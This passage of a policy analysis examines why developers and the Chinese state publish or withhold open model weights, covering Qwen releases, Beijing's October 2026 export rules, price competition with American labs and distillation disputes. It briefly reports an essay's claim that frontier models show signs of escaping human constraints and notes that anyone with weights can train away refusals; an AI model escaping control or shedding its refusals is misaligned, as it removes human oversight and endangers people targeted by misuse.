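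Those months have some value. Qwen3.8-27B took roughly four months to overtake Qwen3.7-Max. With the baseline rates in Commey's formula for a defenders' head start, a lead of that length would succeed about half the time. The real chance is probably lower, because the formula assumes that only defenders have the model during the lead. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max to the public, so attackers can try to use it too, and many defenders may not use it to look for flaws.

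By testing its smaller models, OpenAI could discover that one had become dangerous and keep it closed too. A developer that instead decides which models to open by their price or position in its product range would publish such a model on schedule. If several developers do this, an ability that first appeared in closed flagships will reach the public without anyone having decided that it was safe to publish.

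The flagship may not stay closed either. Alibaba kept its Max models closed for a year and a half, released the weights of one within weeks of a strong release by Moonshot, and kept the next one closed. Its customers and competitors had changed over that time, and in the Qwen4-Max launch post it made no commitment to keep the weights closed. If another open model takes enough of its business, Alibaba could release Qwen4-Max's weights for the same commercial reasons it now withholds them.

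## What Chinese state policy rewards and what it may restrict

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November 2026, four months after Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged the world to encourage open-source AI. Nothing public suggests that the government punished the company for it. The government therefore probably does not order companies to publish their weights, but it may reward or simply permit publication. Once models become dangerous, a company under orders would still publish them, but one that only had permission would have to stop as soon as the government withdrew it.

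A state reward, the term s in the release calculation, changes the decision only if the developer would lose the reward by keeping its model closed. In the worked example, a payment of 30 for publishing raised the limit on χ from 0.04 to 0.10. If the state paid the same 30 to any successful AI company, open or closed, the limit would stay at 0.04. General support for Chinese AI companies therefore does not push them to publish.

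### What the policy texts ask for

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces Xi's phrase "open source and openness" (开源开放) to a national AI plan of 2017, when it meant sharing technical advances of many kinds. Later documents repeated the idea. The table draws on Webster, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), and *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026). The last row comes from the official text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026).

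| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | "open source and openness" in AI generally |
| 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) | open-source communities, and more sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | one line encouraging open-source AI |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | open-source work across borders and shared AI resources |
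| "AI Plus" Opinions (2025) | a thriving open-source ecosystem |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai (17 July 2026) | encouragement of open source, openness, collaboration and sharing |

Jin and colleagues argue that this support is more than symbolic, because five-year plans influence public investment and what local governments do. But they do not identify any grant, computing voucher or government contract that depends on a developer publishing its weights. Xi's speech promised resources, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, but none for companies that release models. He also mentioned the five-year plan that began in 2026, but did not connect it to open source.

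China could stop publishing its best models and still say that it supports open source, because the term is broad. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that Chinese uses the same term for open-source software and open-weight models, and that the state news agency Xinhua applied the slogan to chip designs in March.

Official praise can still help a company. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says people throughout the Chinese system cite Xi's words in regulatory fights and grant applications. A developer with open models can therefore probably make a better case for money or lenient treatment, though this reward for openness is small and uncertain.

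### Why open weights suit Beijing

The Chinese government has its own reasons to favor open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) starts with China's shortage of computing power. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, developers abroad can improve the model on their own machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

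Chinese chip makers benefit too, because they can adjust their products to run a model whose weights they have. They need the help, since by Liang's estimate it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Government offices, banks and the armed forces also want models that they can run offline on secret data and that no supplier can cut off.

American policy may have strengthened this last reason. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers copied projects related to language models on GitHub around major American policy decisions, such as new chip export controls. Weekly copies rose by an average of 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. These increases fit the idea that people value technology more when nobody can take it away from them. But they are small, and other events could have contributed to them. They also measure programmers' interest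 in open tools, not companies' decisions to release models.

Some of these benefits don't require releasing the weights publicly. A developer could give its weights only to Chinese ministries, banks and chip makers, under contract. China would lose foreign programmers' improvements and the influence it gains when other countries use its models, but it would keep the benefits for its own chips and secret data. The government would therefore lose less by restricting the most capable models than its enthusiasm for open source suggests.

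### Who invested in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's latest funding round is the clearest case of state money going to an open-weight developer. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported in October that powerful state-backed institutions had invested. According to 智东西, which summarised the report, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. State investors provided about 27% of it, up from 2% of the first round.

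Company records confirmed several of the names in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the largest contributors were the internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL, at about 9.6% of the round each. China Mobile and a company owned by Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7%, and China Telecom also invested.

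The state's share of the company is still small. The second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, and the state investors among them hold less than 5% if everyone paid the same price. The national AI fund put in only 1 billion yuan in each round, but in the first it got better terms than anyone else. Every other investor in that round had to put its money into an entity held by Liang, give up its votes and agree not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner.

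This money cannot explain why DeepSeek began publishing its models, because it came later. The company released R1 in January 2025 and V4-Pro in April 2026, and *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek closed its first outside funding in June 2026. The state investors may have been rewarding DeepSeek's openness, but they may equally have wanted a stake in one of China's best AI companies. None of the reported terms requires DeepSeek to keep publishing.

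The investment could make DeepSeek more or less likely to keep releasing open-weight models. State shareholders might want its models to spread abroad, or, like other shareholders, they might prefer the income from a closed model. Their stake would also make it harder for DeepSeek to ignore a quiet government request to hold a model back, although that would be hard for a Chinese company even without state shareholders.

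### Order, reward or permission

There is little evidence that the state orders companies to release open models. At the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, the chair's statement called an open-source ecosystem an important path for AI development, but also said that governments should respect companies' independent choices on matters such as intellectual property, according to The Strategist. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. A Z.ai product director told an interviewer that the company changed its mind after DeepSeek's R1 showed how famous an open model could make its developer. He added that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to release open models to enter the US market.

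The strongest evidence of some government pressure is Alibaba's promise on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, to open Qwen3.8-Max. The Strategist describes the speech as the likely reason. But Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the timing fits commercial rivalry equally well. Alibaba then kept its next flagship closed, which it probably would not have done if it had taken Xi's speech as an instruction.

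There is better evidence that the state rewards openness, though the known rewards are modest. Companies get praise they can cite, and DeepSeek got investment that may or may not have been related to its releases. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) concludes that government support played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause, and warns that this support may not continue.

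The evidence is strongest that the Chinese government permits open-weight releases. Webster says the government can certainly stop a company from releasing weights, by law or by other means, and it did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He concludes that officials did not consider these releases an unacceptable risk. That conclusion may assume too much, since officials can also allow a release because they have not examined the danger or cannot agree on what to do.

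If the state mainly permits releases, Chinese companies publish models for their own commercial reasons, and the government's main influence is its power to block releases. It could also deter companies without a formal ban. In the worked example, any penalty above 20 would make keeping a model closed more profitable than releasing it.

### The security half of the policy

Xi gave security as much prominence as openness in Shanghai. Right after encouraging open source, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also said that China gives equal weight to development and security. Webster notes that this principle also appears in one of the country's main regulations on generative AI.

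Xi Jinping's warnings about AI have become sharper. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China needed new AI laws and better monitoring of risks, according to a state media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. On 8 July 2026 he told Chinese scientists that AI's double-edged nature was increasingly apparent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it was going wrong.

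Nine days later, Xi ended the Shanghai speech with a call to keep improving measures against "loss of control". Sheehan had expected a fully committed China to endorse open source more strongly. He also noticed that Xi introduced the closing passage with an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which may mean that the current policy will last only while circumstances stay the same. But he cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can mean humanity's control over AI, the state's control over technology, or the safe running of industrial machinery.

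*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has been more explicit. It published the essay *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* in the week of the speech, and *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in November. The second essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. On 3 November China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life, the news site ifeng reported.

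These statements show that fear of advanced AI has reached the centre of Chinese politics. They are weaker evidence that China will restrict open weights, because closed AI systems could also escape their developers' control. An essay is also not binding, and a future law could require tests or filtered training data while still letting developers release weights.

### The July meetings and the court roundtable

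The first specific sign of restrictions came in July 2026, when Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that officials had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, the planning agency attended, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies present.

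Two of the sources said the discussions covered both closed and more open models. One said officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Three weeks after the report, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.

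Lawyers had already discussed what a restriction might look like. In May, the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed three tiers, as Cheung and Wang describe:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with the regulator.
- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
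- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or its developer could open it only within tightly controlled limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's criterion is much closer to a dangerous capability threshold than Chen's tiers, which depend on how important a technology is to the nation.

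None of this was law by August, when Cheung and Wang were writing, but the idea had spread beyond academics. In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience.

### The October export rules

In October, China's commerce ministry turned part of this discussion into draft rules that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. The ministry also required companies, effective immediately and until the final list is in force, to register before transferring any of these technologies abroad or licensing them for use there.

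The proposed list covers skills that make open-weight models dangerous. It would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson said attackers could use the listed technologies, including malicious code generation, against critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also said these technologies could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained them.

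The same draft makes open release easy. The table shows how it would treat different ways of supplying a restricted AI technology to foreigners.

| Way of supplying the technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | no export licence needed |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | no export licence needed |
| Publication as open source | automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | automatic licence |
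| Other local installation abroad | ordinary licence |
| Anything already public through open source or academic papers | not covered |

An automatic licence lets a company export more or less as soon as it reports what it is doing. A developer that installs a model for one customer in Brazil may need an ordinary licence, but a developer that publishes the weights for everyone gets an automatic one. The draft therefore gives developers a small reward for publishing weights rather than transferring them privately. It gives publication no advantage over a closed service, which needs no licence.

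Developers have already used the interim system. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account added that companies could continue with their commercial plans as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Alibaba published the weights of its small Qwen4 model in December.

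The ministry could still turn the rules into a way to stop a release. Once companies have to report a model before publishing it, the ministry knows about it in advance and could replace the automatic licence with a real review. Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

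The effect on open-weight releases depends largely on what counts as a banned technology. A specialised program for producing malware clearly would. A general model that can also write malware is harder to classify, because that ability comes with being good at programming. If the ministry treated such a model as banned technology, the developer presumably could not get an automatic licence and so could not publish it. If the ban covers only specialised programs, a model like GLM-5.3 could be published much as before.

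The exemption for public technology also gives developers that expect stricter treatment later a reason to publish early, because anything published before the final rules take effect stays exempt from them.

### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster, who edits the DigiChina Project at Stanford, expects officials to stop open releases only when the security risks outweigh the economic and reputational benefits and cannot be reduced in another way. He considers several events that could lead them to stop.

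Webster doubts some observers' prediction that the Communist Party will turn against open models when its opponents can use them to get around censorship. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, so a capable model would not give a dissident a safe way to reach an audience. Webster also notes that the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle as smaller models improve, but the difficulty of reaching an audience remains.

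Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to trigger restrictions. Criminals or hostile states could use a Chinese model against Chinese systems, and an attack on another country using such a model could damage China's reputation, much as the Covid pandemic did. But Webster does not expect a high test score alone to trigger restrictions. China was already vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, and the American government has strong models of its own. A new open model makes a decisive difference only to an attacker who wants to harm China, has the skill and computing power to use the model, and could not have done so with existing tools.

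Attackers may need far fewer resources than Webster supposes. When Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on Firefox, each cost about $1,000. Many ordinary criminals could afford that, and Chinese companies are as exposed to them as anyone.

Concern about biological or chemical weapons could also change officials' minds, especially if a laboratory demonstration showed that a model had helped make one. Even then, Webster thinks the government might let developers keep publishing models but require them to filter their training data or train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals would be a weak remedy, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

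His last argument, that China can learn from being behind, seems doubtful after the events of 2026. He reasons that if the best Chinese models trail the American ones by about six months, new dangers should appear in the United States first, and Beijing would have time to block the next Chinese release. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April did give Beijing months of warning before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August or early September. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. But the commerce ministry didn't propose its export rules until mid-October, after GLM-5.3 had been released.

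GLM-5.3's weights were released just after Webster's article appeared, so the model is also a useful test of other predictions. In July, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, who thought China might find open models too dangerous to release as they approached the level of Mythos. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, predicted that regulators would eventually restrict very capable models because some of the hacking would make the Party look bad.

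The Strategist reports Sheehan's view that the Party is unlikely to give up open source because it brings too many political advantages. The Strategist itself expects China to keep publishing many models, but perhaps not a frontier model of unprecedented power.

So far, events favour those who expected openness to continue. Nothing public shows that officials tried to stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. But Witzke and Lawfare did not say when the restrictions they expected would come, and the October draft moves in that direction. Hardly anyone predicts that China will close all its models. The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous the best models must become before the government steps in, and the government has not specified a threshold.

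Webster and Lawfare both expect officials to respond to harm that reaches China or embarrasses its leaders. If they are right, the Chinese government has something like the developer's χ, because it counts only part of the harm a release does. Beijing would probably care far more about an attack on a hospital in Shanghai than about an identical attack in São Paulo, unless the world blamed China for the second one. A model could therefore do serious harm abroad for some time before the government acted.

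### Keeping technology at home and preventing harm

China might also stop a release to keep valuable technology out of foreign hands, even where misuse is not the concern. Much of what officials discussed in July had this aim, including penalties for theft and limits on who may invest. In April the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. The commerce ministry says its export rules are meant to prevent misuse and improper spread of the technology and are not aimed at any country. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also describes the draft as a move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington.

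Either kind of limit would keep a model's weights off the public internet, but the two would cover different models. A government that wants to protect a technological lead would hold back its most advanced work, even harmless work such as a much cheaper way to train models. It would have little reason to hold back a model that trailed American ones, because its main rival would learn little from it. This kind of restriction becomes more likely as Chinese developers catch up.

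A government that wants to prevent harm would consider what criminals could do with a model, even if the technology behind it is ordinary. Suppose a small company uses well-known methods to retrain public weights for hacking. The new model contains no Chinese secrets, and under the October draft its developer could argue that all its technology is public and therefore exempt. But Huang's list would forbid publishing the model if it could find weaknesses in computer systems.

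## Using open models to undercut American closed models

Free models could also serve China by taking business from American AI companies. Those companies pay for each new model with money from customers and investors, and a free model of similar quality could reduce both. A Chinese developer or official who wanted that result would have a reason to publish weights even when publishing earned little. The proposed mechanism works like this:

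1. A developer publishes the weights of a model close to the frontier.
2. Many hosts offer the same model, and competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.
3. Closed developers lose customers unless they cut their prices or stay clearly ahead.
4. Their income no longer covers the next model, investors hesitate to make up the difference, and American progress slows.

Kimi K3 was close enough to the frontier to start this process. When it launched in July 2026, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by a researcher at Italy's central bank.

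### What equal work costs

Prices per token can mislead because some models generate far more tokens than others to finish the same job. Artificial Analysis therefore also records the cost of running its full set of tests on each model. The table gives the July 2026 figures that Taboga collected.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $50 | $5,631 |
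| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $6 | $640 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the whole job cost only 29% less because Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. It was the slowest of the six models. The cheapest was Grok 4.5, a closed American model that was somewhat less capable than the leading models.

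DeepSeek undercuts American prices much further. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that at the end of July DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8, and that its V4 Flash model came close to Opus on tests of complex coding.

Competition among hosts has not always pushed prices down to running costs. Several hosts charge about as much as Moonshot for Kimi K3, and the share of revenue that Moonshot wants from hosts discourages them from charging less. Prices can also rise. *Alibaba quietly tripled DeepSeek prices* (Calloway, 2026) reported in October that Alibaba had raised its output price for V4 Flash from $0.40 to $1.32 per million tokens. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported that DeepSeek itself had raised V4-Pro's peak output price to 27 yuan (about $4) in August.

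Even at $1.32, V4 Flash cost about a nineteenth as much as Opus 4.8. Customers can also run V4 Flash themselves instead of paying a host. A bar in Beijing runs it on two workstations and gives its patrons free access, according to B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026). Hosts therefore cannot charge much more for a small model than customers would spend to run it themselves.

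### Who has switched

OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, publishes the most widely quoted usage counts. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones handled 19 trillion. These totals appear to leave out the roughly 80 trillion tokens handled by models below the top nine, so they do not show either country's true share.

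OpenRouter also doesn't count AI use that customers buy directly from developers or cloud providers, run on their own machines, or get through apps such as ChatGPT. Its users can switch models easily, so they probably respond to prices more than large companies with long contracts do.

Spending gives a different picture from tokens. The table shows estimates for OpenRouter by the brokerage CLSA, from 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026).

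| Developers | Tokens, January 2026 | Tokens, September 2026 | Spending, January 2026 | Spending, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 22% | 65% | 6% | 30% |
| American | 65% | 31% | 94% | 70% |

American models earned about five times as much per token as Chinese models in September. CLSA also estimates that weekly spending on Chinese models had grown 27-fold since the start of the year. Combined with the shares in the table, this implies that spending on the platform's American models roughly quadrupled, even though Chinese developers took much of the growth.

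On OpenRouter, American companies sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from early February to early July, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Lindy, a start-up that spent more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll, moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek V4 because it was ten times cheaper, as Michigan Public reported in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

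Other customers pay for the most capable models only for complex tasks and use cheap open models for the rest, which can cut their bills by up to 95%, according to Semafor. The most expensive closed models are therefore least likely to lose business on tasks that open models cannot yet do.

### Price cuts and money for the next model

American developers cut their prices in the summer of 2026, according to 虎嗅's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026). OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's output price from $30 to $20 for three months. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic also tried to stay ahead by releasing Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

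Chinese competition was only one cause of the price cuts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) links the cheaper models to customers leaving for Chinese rivals. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already considering price cuts in June, before Kimi K3 was released, because it expected Anthropic to cut prices. OpenAI said that more efficient models had lowered its costs.

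There is little sign so far that Anthropic is running out of money for new models. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, during the price war, although Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth slowed. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which Rijo (2026) attributes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* to $5 billion of short-term computing. Anthropic would probably not have needed to rent so much extra computing if it were losing its customers.

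The greater danger to Anthropic is that its growth will slow further. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its computing and other commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, while its annualized revenue at the end of October was about $81 billion. Cheap open models could therefore hurt the company without reducing its current revenue, if they kept revenue from growing as fast as its costs.

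### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors' reactions are further evidence of who stands to lose. Taboga measured how share prices changed around two Chinese releases, from the close on the first day of a short window to the close on the last. The window for DeepSeek's R1 was 24 to 27 January 2025, a few days after the release, because prices moved mainly once usage figures and analyses had circulated. The window for Kimi K3 was 15 to 17 July 2026.

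| Index or company | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | not available | −35.1% |

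Share prices fell by almost the same amount overall after the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies were affected. R1's low reported costs suggested that AI would need fewer chips, so investors sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, and in Taboga's comparison the shares that fell most were those of Chinese developers selling similar models. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, hardly moved.

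These figures do not show how much of each fall the releases caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were reassessing chip makers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3's weights until 27 July, so the July figures cannot separate the effect of open weights from the effect of another strong competitor.

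Taboga concludes that open models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Customers buy a service with tools, support, security and enough computers to run it, and a file of weights provides none of these. Taboga compares this with the 1990s, when free software spread and companies such as Microsoft and Oracle eventually found ways to profit from it. Demand for chips also held up after R1, with Nvidia's quarterly revenue rising from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

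Taboga also warns that laboratories relying mainly on selling access to models could lose their margins before they develop other sources of revenue. The comparison with software may understate this risk, because AI developers have to pay for an expensive new model every few months to keep their lead.

### The effect of chip controls

American export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to win by using more computing power, but models that need less of it would reduce the American advantage. Jin and colleagues found that after the controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards making models cheaper to run and adapt. This work helps Chinese developers charge less, whether or not they publish their weights.

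The study estimates that Chinese programmers made about one extra copy a week for every eight GitHub projects. The estimate covers the weeks around four American decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip making, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

The researchers inferred a programmer's country from the time of day, counting all activity up to hour 17 as Chinese. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so this group probably includes activity from most of Europe's working day and the morning on the American east coast. DeepSeek also released its V3 model in the period after the December 2024 controls, which could have increased copying by itself. Both problems weaken the case that chip controls caused the extra copying.

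### The dispute over distillation

American laboratories say some Chinese developers are undercutting them by copying their models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot and said those exchanges focused on coding, tool use and long tasks. If distillation like this works well, American laboratories pay for research that helps cheaper rivals take their customers.

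Moonshot denied Kratsios's separate accusation in July that it had copied Claude Fable. But Taboga writes that the company has neither confirmed nor denied training Kimi K3 on data like that described in February. Nobody has publicly settled the dispute.

There are technical reasons to doubt that copying explains most of Kimi K3's ability. A model trained to imitate another learns from the situations the original gets into, but its own mistakes take it into different ones. If it departs from the original's behaviour with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

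1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has about a 10% chance of making at least one error in a 10-step task and a 63% chance in a 100-step task. A model trained only to imitate another may be unable to recover from these errors. Closed developers also hide much of their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. DeepSeek successfully distilled R1 into a smaller model, but this is weak evidence that distilling closed models would work as well, because DeepSeek had full access to R1.

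However, Kimi K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, where simple imitation should have worked badly, so Moonshot probably did a lot of effective training of its own, even if it also used Claude's answers. Copying would show only that Moonshot wanted to catch up cheaply, and it would have the same reason to copy if it kept its models closed.

### Whether anyone intends the damage

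Some analysts see a plan to damage American companies. TechInsights' *Invert the American Model* (2026) describes Chinese price cuts as a deliberate strategy. Chinese state media also treat model usage as a national contest. In the Global Times article *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, Chu (2026) counts the weeks Chinese models have led American ones on OpenRouter. This shows pride in winning customers, which is weak evidence of a plan to damage American companies.

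Some Chinese companies can get state vouchers for computing power and data, which makes low prices easier to sustain. But Taboga cautions against treating any particular model's price as a subsidy, since good engineering and commercial strategy also lower prices. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents link openness to building a community of developers, setting technical standards and making China less dependent on foreign technology. The documents did not list weakening foreign laboratories as an aim, though a government with that aim might not publish it.

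The companies' behaviour fits ordinary competition better. Jiang (2026) reports in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that DeepSeek started a price war in May with a permanent 75% discount, and Chinese rivals such as Xiaomi had to respond. In August, DeepSeek raised its prices while OpenAI was cutting its own. A company trying to deprive OpenAI of income would have kept its prices low. Moonshot likewise wants a share of what American cloud providers earn from Kimi K3, which makes the model more expensive for American customers.

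No known release required a Chinese developer to give up profit just to hurt an American one. Chinese officials may still welcome the damage to American developers, and this could make them slower to block a release.

### What this motive implies at a dangerous threshold

A state that valued American losses could reward developers for causing them. Suppose publishing a model would cost American laboratories 200 in sales, and the Chinese state would pay the developer a tenth of that. The developer in the worked example would then gain another 20 by publishing, which would raise the limit on χ, the share of harm it bears, from 0.04 to 0.08. The reward would shrink if another company had already published an equivalent model, because American laboratories would already have lost most of those customers.

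The incentive to undercut American laboratories is strongest when an open model is nearly as capable as the best closed ones, since a much weaker model cannot take customers who pay for difficult work. A model that capable is also likely to give attackers abilities that no earlier open model had. This incentive to publish would therefore be strongest when the marginal risk is high.

But a developer can undercut American closed models in much of the market without publishing its most dangerous model. The four most-used models on OpenRouter in late November were all "Flash" models, the cheaper versions that Chinese developers make for routine work. A developer could test and publish models like these and keep its flagship closed, giving up only the chance to undercut the most expensive American models.

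A Chinese developer that took the lead would have high prices of its own to protect. Moonshot already charges more than three and a half times as much for Kimi K3's output as for its predecessor's. In the worked example, a developer that could earn 130 from closed sales would keep its model closed, because publishing would bring in only 120 even with the extra 20. The state would have to pay at least 30 to change that decision. It would also have less reason to pay, because the company could win American laboratories' customers by selling them a better model.

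## Foreign influence and dependence through open models

A country that supplies open weights may gain some influence because foreign universities and governments can build on them. A better closed model could win customers from American laboratories, but these institutions would only be renting it. Programmers who adapt an open model learn its tools and quirks, and the adapted versions may keep the original's political slant. Users may buy the supplier's cloud services or chips because they work well with the model, and other companies may design products around a model that many people already use. The supplier also earns goodwill by giving away something valuable.

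If these effects are strong, a government has a reason to reward releases that earn the developer little, which would raise s in the release calculation.

### Downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face had 151,448 Qwen derivatives in an August 2026 count, 2.6 times the number for all of Meta's models, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Google's models had 82,506. Outsiders were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, according to a passage from the count, quoted by Constellation Research.

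*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Chinese developers had a smaller share, 41%, of a year's downloads of all kinds of model on Hugging Face (Hugging Face, 2026).

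These download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. In Lambert and Brand's data, every request for a model file counts as a download, so a company whose software fetches a small model for each automatic test can generate thousands of downloads, while a bank that copies a model once and serves a million customers generates one. Companies' own totals also need to be read with care. Alibaba says Qwen has had more than 3 billion downloads, but *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports this as a six-month figure and China Daily reports it as an all-time one.

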